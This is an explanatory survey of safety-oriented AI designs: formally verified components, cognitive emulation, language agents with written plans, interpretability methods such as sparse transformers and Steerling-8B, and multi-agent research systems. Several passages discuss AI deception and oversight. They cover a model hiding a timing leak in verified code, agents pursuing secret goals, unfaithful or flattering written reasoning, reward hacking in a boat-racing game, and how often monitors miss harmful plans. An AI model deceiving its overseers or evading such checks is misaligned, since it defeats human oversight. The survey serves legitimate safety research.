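davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the internet. An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides some reason for optimism. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. But proofs had always become very laborious for larger programs, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this.

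In its latest funding call, ARIA asks teams to build verified components in eight-week cycles, after which a separate group tries to break them. This is a sensible addition to proof because a successful attack on correctly verified software can reveal an assumption that doesn't hold in practice.

The programme's public results were still preparatory in October 2026. ARIA had yet to announce the winners of its first cybersecurity call. The team behind its featured project, SAILS, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. These steps may lead to a system with a useful guarantee, but they don't yet show that AI can make such guarantees affordable for large systems.

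### What the change says about specialised systems

The cancelled track fits the earlier argument about sharing the cost of one general model. ARIA could have spent £18 million on abilities that much richer companies were likely to supply anyway. But this was a funder's forecast, and no team built the specialised system for comparison. The cancellation is modest evidence that specialised AI research struggles to keep up with general models, but we can't infer from it whether a specialised system would have been safer.

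Specialisation may have had a safety advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training a proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would know little about the outside world and have few opportunities to influence it, much like one of Drexler's narrow services. A general model doing the same job would not have its knowledge limited in this way, although the proof checker could still reject its mistakes.

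The programme still includes bounded components, however. A general model can write a firewall, a checker can verify it, and the firewall can then run without the model. A firewall doesn't need broad understanding to do its job, so Ngo's objection about tasks that are hard to divide barely applies. The approach is most promising for products like this, which people can specify precisely and which can run without a general model.

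Formal verification does less to control the general model itself. Suppose a model writes a firewall with a proof that it blocks all unauthorised traffic, but includes a way to leak secrets through the timing of permitted messages. The proof can still be valid if the specification doesn't mention timing. Ammann says the agents needn't be blindly trusted, but that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

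## 2023-2026: Small models joined by readable steps

Verified programs like the firewall Ammann hopes to produce can't do every job, because many jobs need judgement at every stage. Two proposals from 2023 rely on many small steps that people can read for that judgement, so that a system can become more capable without a more powerful model at its centre. The first came from Conjecture, a London company that wanted to replace the usual way of building AI. The second is an argument that agents built on ordinary language models are already comparatively safe, because they write down their goals and plans.

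### Cognitive emulation

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. Its main safety proposal, set out in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), is to build systems whose limits people can predict. The company considers this far simpler than building an AGI with the right goals.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Developers usually add abilities by adding Magic, and they may not know what they have added. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture wants to use as little Magic as possible and to record where it is used. This approach is modeled on the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe uses of memory and requires programmers to label the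 exceptions, so reviewers know where to look.

"Emulation" here means copying the steps of human reasoning, not simulating neurons. A step can run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produces what a person's reasoning would and does nothing else in the background.

Conjecture gave no worked example, but suppose a firm wants to automate the checking of suppliers' invoices. One general model could read each invoice and decide whether to pay it. A cognitive emulation might follow the accountant's own procedure:

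1. A small language model copies the items and amounts from the invoice into a form.
2. Ordinary code compares the form with the original order.
3. If they differ, a second model reads the emails with the supplier and writes a short explanation.
4. Code pays the invoices that match and sends the rest, with the explanations, to an accountant.

The Magic is in steps 1 and 3. The firm can test step 1 on thousands of old invoices, and step 3 can't pay anyone, whatever it writes. The accountant can also change the procedure. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) presents this as one of the advantages of its approach. It proposes training models for specific tasks, using them sparingly and collecting the working procedures in libraries. The plan keeps a person involved and uses no autonomous agents.

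Drexler also wanted bounded components, but he expected them to stay opaque and relied on controls around them. Conjecture hopes to move much of the thinking out of the components and into the steps between them, where people can read it.

Keeping each system within the human range of abilities is also meant to let laws, contracts and audits go on working, since they were designed around roughly human abilities. Conjecture proposes testing whether an organisation could replace a person with a cognitive emulation without much change in how the organisation behaves. Careful users could then apply these systems to harder safety problems before anyone deploys an AGI.

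### Questions about competitiveness and detail

Conjecture admits that this is a slower path to AGI, and its own comparison of two chess computers is discouraging. Deep Blue took a lot of specialised human work, but the later AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is much stronger and in some ways simpler. Sutton had already used chess to make the same point in *The Bitter Lesson*.

Conjecture also withheld most of the technical detail because it thought other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. This left readers of *Cognitive Emulation* with little to evaluate. One asked for a concrete research path, and another said the proposal listed desirable properties without a "how". A third thought such a system would be harder to build than any other AGI because it resembled the AI that people had tried and failed to build before deep learning.

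One reader also worried about timing, and would have liked the project much more if it had started seven years earlier. Another replied that a competitor joined the race to sequence the human genome about seven years late, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. The example shows that a late start can be overcome, but that competitor had a faster method, while Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

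A chess player objected to Conjecture's goal of building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". He said he looks only a few moves ahead, no further than he did as a beginner. He improved by playing many games and solving puzzles, which trained an intuition for good moves that he can't explain. To him, AlphaZero seemed to play the same way. If other skills are like this, copying human reasoning faithfully means copying a lot of Magic, and the readable steps will cover only the easier part. The invoice system avoids this problem because accountants already have a written procedure.

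A system can exceed human level even if none of its components does. A thousand copies of a human-level model running at 20 times human speed would do 20,000 person-years of thinking each year. Limits on each component would therefore need to be combined with limits on how many copies run, how fast they run, and what they may do together.

One reader asked whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban end-to-end systems if cognitive emulation couldn't compete. Leahy and Alfour (2024) partly answered this in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, writing that their plan assumes people will choose not to go straight for superintelligence.

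### The cognitive software roadmap

By the end of 2024, Leahy and Alfour were describing their work as "cognitive software". They meant programs for jobs that you could explain on a sheet of paper and give to an intern, but that ordinary code couldn't yet do. They wanted to apply good software engineering practices to these programs, such as dividing them into modules and testing each one.

Leahy and Alfour illustrate the alternative with a story from an online forum about Oracle's database. Its code was reportedly so tangled that engineers ran millions of tests after changing a single line. They think neural networks are worse, because engineers can't test the parts of a network separately.

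The roadmap has five overlapping phases. The first is Tactics, a platform that lets a developer put a language model behind a web service with as little as one line of code. The second is CTAC, a programming language that its developers describe as an early proof of concept. They want it to have built-in commands for things that are awkward in other languages, such as stopping a program for human review when its recent steps look wrong.

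The third phase is meant to extend the range of tasks without making the model more powerful. Its inspiration is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager stores the programs that work and reuses them in harder tasks. Its new skills therefore accumulate as code, which people can inspect before it runs, while it runs and afterwards.

But Voyager's library also shows how readability can decline as a system grows. It began with sensible programs such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", and later contained "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A person can easily read any one of these programs, but a library of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs that might interact. Leahy and Alfour say that keeping such a collection orderly is the main problem to solve in this phase.

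In the fourth phase, developers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it generalised from each piece, and undo the change if they didn't like the result. Ideally they would start with an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. Conjecture couldn't afford to train one, so it was studying how to add knowledge to existing models in a controlled way. One aim is to teach a model to code without it also picking up human psychology from programmers' comments. Leahy and Alfour call this research highly speculative but claim significant progress, without giving results.

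Cognitive emulation itself is the fifth phase, and Conjecture's public work is mostly from the first two. In December 2024, Conjecture published tutorials on using Tactics to make a text-based game and a clone of the web game Infinite Craft. An undated product page, Conjecture's *Tactics*, invites businesses to become partners. The tutorials show that the platform can run small applications. Neither the tutorials nor the page compares a cognitive emulation with a general model on the same job, so whether the approach is competitive remains an open question. Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, gave the company's size as 20 people, so its lack of results is limited evidence about the idea.

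### Agents that keep their plans in words

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a similar safety benefit was already available. They define a language agent as a language model combined with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals and plans. A program controls when the model reads the files, what it adds to them and when it acts.

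Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident is a language agent. A resident starts with a written backstory and keeps a running memory, in writing, of what happens. A language model rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking his neighbours for votes, and anyone could find out why by reading his memories and plan.

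Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design helps with three problems. One is that a reward can fail to express what the developer wants. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. A developer can instead tell a language agent to try to win.

A second problem is that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in a world with few keys, and it kept collecting keys even when it had more than it needed. A language model has already learned that keys are for opening things. The third problem is opacity. The files help because they show the agent's goals and plans, though the network that writes them remains unreadable.

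The first argument is weaker than the other two. Stating the goal in words removes the need for a new reward for each task, but the model learned how to respond to words in training, and that training can also use a bad reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite evidence that training on human feedback makes language models tell users what they want to hear. An agent built on such a model might write a flattering plan in clear English.

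### From 10% to 0.05%

To show how much language agents might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from advanced AI. Carlsmith divides the path from AGI to catastrophe into four conditions, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities to get the risk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then make two revised estimates, lowering the first three probabilities by a lot in one and more cautiously in the other.

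| Condition | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Resulting risk | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

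They offer these numbers as illustrations, and no experiment supports the size of the reductions. The calculation also hides a common cause of failure. All three reductions depend on the written goals and plans actually governing what the agent does. Let $f$ be the probability that they don't, and suppose that the risk then stays at 10%. With the large reductions, the overall risk is

$$R=f\times10\%+(1-f)\times0.05\%$$

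If $f$ is 20%, the risk is about 2%, or roughly 40 times the optimistic figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case in which the sentences are misleading, so reducing $f$ would lower it much more than further improving how the agents perform when the sentences aren't misleading.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that a future model might use an agent to pursue secret goals of its own. They say that the model isn't told its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and wouldn't know how. They add that it can't remember a long-term scheme without writing it in the agent's files, where people could find it. The argument about memory is still useful, but the first argument is weaker now because developers train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, which can teach a model how its words become actions.

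A reader also asked Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini whether language agents would be too slow to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect these agents to be more capable than rival designs, but admit that they may struggle with skills that need practice. They suggest adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. This would bring back some of the training they wanted to avoid, but only inside bounded components.

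The argument covers only loss of control. An agent that reliably does what it is told is also useful to a criminal. The philosopher Yum therefore argues that making AI easier to align could make people less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but points out that the original claim was about misalignment. Conjecture says its design would replace a risk of misalignment with a risk of misuse.

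### Christiano's case for building agents from weaker models

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more technical case in 2023. He thought the main danger came from training ever larger black boxes to get results. An agent that combines many steps, each of which a person can understand, can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He expected a weaker model to be less likely to deceive its developers. Each step can also aim at what a person would approve of, so developers don't need to reward the agent for a measurable result that it might reach unacceptably.

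But better agents also attract investment, which speeds up AI and leaves less time to prepare. Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained now through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because others would have fewer easy improvements left to find. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much to safety research once AI was more powerful. On these figures the loss and the gain cancel out, since $0.5\times2=1$. He said he was ambivalent about the overall effect, leaning only slightly towards positive.

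One critic accepted that agents made of readable steps would be safer but doubted that developers would keep building them that way. He expected companies to train agents end-to-end on long, complicated tasks, which he thought was one of the worst approaches for building AI that people can check. He also predicted that as models improved, their written reasoning would become a less accurate guide to their behaviour. Christiano replied that writing out intermediate steps already made a large difference to performance and offered to bet that the difference would grow.

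Both could be right, because long written reasoning can improve a model's answers without accurately showing how the model reached them. Christiano's own plan would also replace several readable steps with one unreadable step. He wanted to use written reasoning to get better answers and then train the model to produce those answers directly. Developers would have a record of how they produced the training data, but not of what the new model does with a particular case.

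### Do the written steps show the real reasoning?

Some kinds of text tell a reader more than others about what a system will do. Voyager's programs are the most informative, because the game runs exactly what the code contains. A person may not know why GPT-4 wrote a program but can work out what it will do. A plan in English is less informative, because a model has to interpret it before acting. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is the least informative of the three, because the answer doesn't have to follow from it.

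In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added a bias to the prompt, for example by having the user remark that the answer was probably B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes chose the suggested answer and wrote an argument for it that never mentioned the suggestion.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried about this, saying that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and that GPT-4 had not made the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts. The first claim is unconvincing, because a working agent reads emails, web pages and its own old notes, any of which can contain a leading suggestion. The GPT-4 result is better evidence, but it covers only one kind of bias in one model, which is now more than three years old.

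A better reason to trust written reasoning on hard tasks is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text has to contain information that the answer depends on. In a later discussion of Christiano's argument, one participant cited experiments in which language models were unreliable at combining even two facts without writing anything down. Another objected that models can answer most questions correctly when they respond immediately, and need to write only at the limit of their ability. If so, the protection would shrink as models improve, because they could do more of a dangerous task without writing about it. The experiments used models that are now old, so the two-fact limit may no longer hold.

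Leaving things out of the text has a large effect on oversight. Let $v$ be the probability that the written steps reveal a harmful plan, and $d$ the probability that a reader notices a plan the steps reveal. The probability of missing it is

$$m=1-vd$$

If $v=0.6$ and $d=0.95$, readers miss 43% of harmful plans, and even perfect readers would miss 40%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having an older, more trusted model check every plan for danger. That could raise $d$ at little expense, but it would not change $v$, which depends on the model that writes the plan.

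Developers can test whether an agent's written plan affects its actions by editing the plan. Suppose the plan is to order from the cheaper of two suppliers, and a tester changes only that sentence so that the plan is to order from the faster one. If the agent then orders from the faster supplier, the sentence affects its choice. If it still orders from the cheaper one, something outside the plan is determining its choice. An agent that passes the test could still be using something besides the plan. Developers would need to repeat the test for each new model, because further training can change how closely a model follows its own text.

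## 2020-2026: What it costs to make the parts themselves readable

Because written plans can mislead, some researchers have tried to build networks whose internal computation people can read. The interpretability cost is the extra compute, labour or lost performance that such a network needs at equal capability. For compute, it can be written as a ratio:

$$r(q)=\frac{C_{\text{readable}}(q)}{C_{\text{ordinary}}(q)}$$

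Here $C(q)$ is the compute needed to reach quality $q$, so $r=1$ means that readability takes no extra compute. Published values of $r$ range from roughly 1 to 1,000, partly because the methods make different things readable.

### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, gave a name to an older idea. In its medical example, one part of a network takes a scan and estimates features that doctors already have words for, such as bone spurs. A second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone:

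$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

The function $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores, and $f$ turns the scores into a prediction. A doctor who disagrees with the bone-spur score can change it and see what happens to the prediction.

Koh and colleagues found that their models had about the same error on the final task as ordinary end-to-end networks. The main drawback was that people had to label the concepts in every training example. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models that match images with text have since removed that requirement, although most of the research is still about classifying images.

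The scores may not mean what their labels suggest. If developers train $f$ and $g$ together, predictions can improve when a concept score also carries unrelated information, which researchers call leakage. For example, a bone-spur score of 0.81 instead of 0.80 could encode something about the patient's age. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced concept scores back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. If $f$ is trained separately on the true labels, training no longer rewards leakage, but $f$ never adjusts to $g$'s mistakes.

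### Setting most weights to zero

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts before training starts, but OpenAI tried a method that works without one. In an ordinary network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discouraged superposition by allowing each neuron only a few connections.

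They did so by forcing most of the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to be exactly zero. At the start of training, every weight can be nonzero. After each update, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

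The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. Every node, such as a neuron, gets a switch $m_i$ that is 1 or 0. At 0, the software freezes the node at its average value, so that it carries no information about the case at hand. A search then minimises

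$$L_{\text{task}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the task error, and the second penalises every node that stays on. The remaining circuit has to reach a fixed error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single mark. Later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the quotation should close. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

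A small circuit could still be misleading, so Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing only its few nodes and leaving the rest of the network running. Performance on the task fell severely.

A second circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. With $b$ open brackets in $n$ pieces of text, the signal is roughly proportional to $b/n$. For two open brackets, this ratio is 0.1 in a text of 20 pieces but only 0.01 in a text of 200, so the model should choose the wrong number of closing brackets in long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers predicted this failure by reading the network, which is the kind of result a safety reviewer would want.

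A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a comparable sparse model would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. This is by far the highest $r$ of any method here, and a compute cap would make these models even harder to train and use.

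Much of the problem is hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. A sparse network's nonzero weights are scattered, so they don't benefit from the faster rate. Training is also wasteful at present, since many neurons end up doing nothing. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they argue that this kind of sparse network can't match the hardware efficiency of dense ones even on specially designed chips, and that training a frontier model this way would be infeasible.

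They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Qwen3-30B, the model inside MADDIE, has around a thousand times as many. Making the network larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, but it also takes more compute.

Making the parts readable also takes researchers' time. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 45 working years. They hope to automate this, but warn that circuits for complex behaviour could be extremely large, or that some behaviour may have no simple description.

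Developers may be able to add readability only where they need it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at each layer. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on line endings in code, had a weaker effect, and both tests used a dense model with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important subjects such as deception. That seems more promising than building a sparse frontier model, though developers would need to show that the counterpart matches the original in the rare cases they care about.

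### Named concepts in a language model

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a much larger model with a less ambitious kind of readability. People can see which concepts contributed to a piece of text, but not every step of the computation. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (word fragments). It fills in blanks within a block of text instead of always writing from left to right.

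Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design. Just before the output, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts. The score of a possible next token $y$ is then

$$\ell_y=k\cdot W_y+u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's set of weights for that token. The part $k$ comes from about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, such as "state elections". The part $u$ comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. Since the output layer only adds these parts up, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

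To get the labels, the company built software that extracted concepts from millions of documents and then tagged over a trillion tokens of training text. The software replaces the hand labelling that early concept bottlenecks needed. But the published training compute, $7.6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, covers only the model's own arithmetic, not the tagging.

### Does Steerling pay a penalty?

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, compares the model with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics:

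| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The six rivals average 57.8, so the claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of them is roughly right. The company also claims that Steerling is ahead of models trained with comparable compute. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about the same compute as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling. LLaDA is also the rival most similar to Steerling, because both work by filling in blanks.

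Even that comparison doesn't isolate how much readability reduces performance. LLaDA's lead comes from mathematics and general knowledge, and Madsen and colleagues admit that their training text contained too little mathematics and code. A poorly chosen training schedule also lowered Steerling's general knowledge late in its main run, which they had to repair with further training.

Their better evidence comes from smaller models, which they trained in pairs with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that readability adds a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. The trend is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates how quickly the readable design improves with scale. The concept layer makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling, so the smallest readable models are at a particular disadvantage.

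Nobody trained an ordinary twin of Steerling at full size, so $r$ at 8 billion parameters remains unknown. The small runs predicted Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, so developers can forecast how a readable model will perform. Measuring the penalty would still require an ordinary twin.

### How much of Steerling can people read?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, both labelled and unlabelled, account for about 88% of Steerling's output scores. If a token's score of 10 consisted of 4 from labelled concepts, 5 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder, the reported share would be 90%, although labelled concepts would account for only 40%.

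The concept labels are also approximate. A language model rated how well a concept's label matched the words that the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The concept layer also comes at the end of the network. A reader can see that "state elections" raised the score of a word, but the earlier layers that activated that concept are as opaque as in any other model. The company says that Steerling is "not a fully transparent model".

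Training a model without the leftover part $\varepsilon$ would force everything through the concepts, but in trials with smaller models this reduced ability so much that Madsen and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$. Guide Labs had earlier reported that removing $\varepsilon$ from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks. Both findings can be true, since a model may need $\varepsilon$ to learn well and rely on it less afterwards.

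In a forum discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts didn't affect its decisions. The output is additive, so each concept changes the score by exactly the amount shown, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. But leakage could still make a label a poor description of the information its concept carries.

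One practical test of a readable model is to change a concept and see whether the text changes. After Steerling's main training run, about a third of the tested concepts never activated, however hard Madsen and colleagues pushed them. After they trained the model to respond to such changes, it scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Naming the concept in a prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version, so direct control was not yet clearly better than prompting. Steerling's third feature traces an output to training data by searching for similar passages, which doesn't show that a passage caused the output.

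In a more discouraging outside test, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the cases that a physician had written, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. They then adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard, trying five strengths. The best strength, which switched the concepts off, corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong.

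This test doesn't show Steerling at its best. Guide Labs had released a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues describe its concept library as medical when it is general. But a hospital couldn't use concept controls that work no better than random changes, even if they are readable.

### Experts that developers can remove

Other designs leave the computation unreadable and try to control where in the network each ability is stored. The starting point is the mixture-of-experts layer, the design in Drexler's translation example, in which a router chooses a few small expert networks for each token $x$:

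$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,M_i(x)$$

Here $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $p_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Developers like these layers because most experts don't run for any given token, which saves compute.

The experts seldom correspond to recognisable subjects. Developers usually train them together with the router to predict text, and often push the router to spread the work evenly among them. Neither goal favours an expert on chemistry over one on commas after dates. The router also chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so a single sentence may pass through many combinations of them. The odd specialities of the translation experts are therefore unsurprising.

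Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, gave each expert a known subject by training it on separate data. They wanted organisations to be able to contribute to a model without sharing private documents. It works as follows:

1. The developers train a model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward layers, which become the expert, and trains the copy on its own documents. The public original runs alongside it without changing.
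3. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router what sort of text its expert is for.
4. The developers combine the experts and these lists into one model, and can tune the router briefly on public text.

The unchanging original in step 2 keeps the experts compatible even though they never train together. Without it, the average score in a test with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of which are active for each token.

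With four experts and a tuned router, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained jointly, scored 46.3 with the same compute, which was enough for only half the data. With twice the compute and all the data, it scored 51.5. Separation therefore didn't lower the average score at equal compute, but FlexOlmo was 3.7 points behind the joint model trained on all the data. On coding, FlexOlmo trailed even at equal compute, scoring 17.3 to the joint model's 22.2. These scores come from only 100 questions per subtask, so small differences may be noise. Running several experts also takes more compute than running one small model, about 2.5 times as much in a version with three active experts.

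Developers can delete an expert and be sure that nothing learned from its private data remains, but the model may still have the ability. The public model alone scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, even though the developers had filtered news out of the public text. The scores for mathematics were 8.2 and 48.5, so removing that expert would make much more difference. Deleting an expert on dangerous biology would help only if public text hadn't already taught the model most of the same material.

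Gradient routing aims at a similar result within one training run. For each training example, developers choose which weights the error signal may change. They could let texts about viruses change only one block of the network, then delete that block before release. The method needs reliable labels for those texts, and the model can perform worse if the rest of it would have benefited from them. Neither method makes the inside of a block readable, but deleting a block limits what a component can do more firmly than a narrow prompt does.

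### Reading an ordinary model afterwards

The alternative is to train the best model possible and study it later, which gives up no performance and works on models that already exist. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula that developers fit to a model's internal values to see whether those values contain a given kind of information.

Basu and colleagues tried this with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The model caught 65 of 144 hazards in its answers. A probe of its internal values did far better, ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model contains nearly all the knowledge the task needs but often fails to act on it.

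The 98% may overstate the probe's performance. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could tell only which collection a case came from would reach about 83%. A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

Correcting the model was harder than reading it. Basu and colleagues pushed its internal values towards those of cases it had answered correctly. At high strength, this fixed 19 of 79 misses and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong, a better balance than they got with Steerling. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the internal values into many separate features. Of these, 3,695 were associated with hazards, but adjusting the top 20 didn't change any answers. They trained the autoencoder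 on just 400 cases, so this is weak evidence about what larger ones can do.

A probe can be useful even if nobody can repair the model. A hospital could send every case that triggers the probe to a doctor, whatever the model had answered. The bigger limitation for safety is that a probe finds only what its developers thought to look for and had examples of. Gao and colleagues followed their model's connections and discovered how it counted brackets, which showed them how to fool it. Methods that can reveal something nobody was looking for are more useful to an overseer, but so far they have worked only in very small models.

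### The costs side by side

The methods differ too much in size and task for a strict ranking, and the entries for Steerling and FlexOlmo rely on their developers' own tests.

| Method | Largest scale tested | Cost | What people can read or locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (2020) | Image classifiers | Similar error on the task; hand labels for every example | Scores for a chosen list of concepts |
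| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for training and use | Complete circuits for a few simple tasks |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Small penalty in small paired models, unknown at full size; tags for a trillion tokens | How much each labelled concept adds to an output |
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion parameters | With four experts, 1.5 points above joint training at equal compute and 3.7 below it at double compute | Which subject's expert handles a token |
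| Linear probe on a finished model | 7 billion parameters | No lost performance; labelled cases for each question | Whether one chosen kind of information is present |

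## 2024-2026: What it costs to join the parts into a working system

Dividing a system into components adds work and delay, even if every component stays opaque. Developers have to define what each component receives and returns, give it enough context, keep components from duplicating work, wait for results, and test the whole system again whenever a component changes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes all of these difficulties in a commercial product that runs on the company's Claude models.

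### Running a team of research agents

Anthropic's system answers questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent makes a plan and creates subagents, which are language models with their own instructions, tools and context. The subagents search different aspects of the question in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these or creates more subagents, and a final agent adds the citations.

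At first, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both looked into supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. These instructions amount to an interface definition, but a language model writes new ones for every question, so engineers can't test them in advance as they would test the interface between two ordinary programs.

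Even with a fixed interface, a multi-agent system can fail on a problem that no agent has reasoned badly about. *MASLab* (2025), which brings many multi-agent systems into one codebase, analyzes errors by one such system, AgentVerse, running on a model with 14 billion parameters. In 57% of its errors on a mathematics benchmark, AgentVerse gave no final answer because of a formatting problem. Newer models probably follow formats better.

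Information can also get lost or distorted as it passes through the lead agent. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long outputs as files and send the lead agent only a reference.

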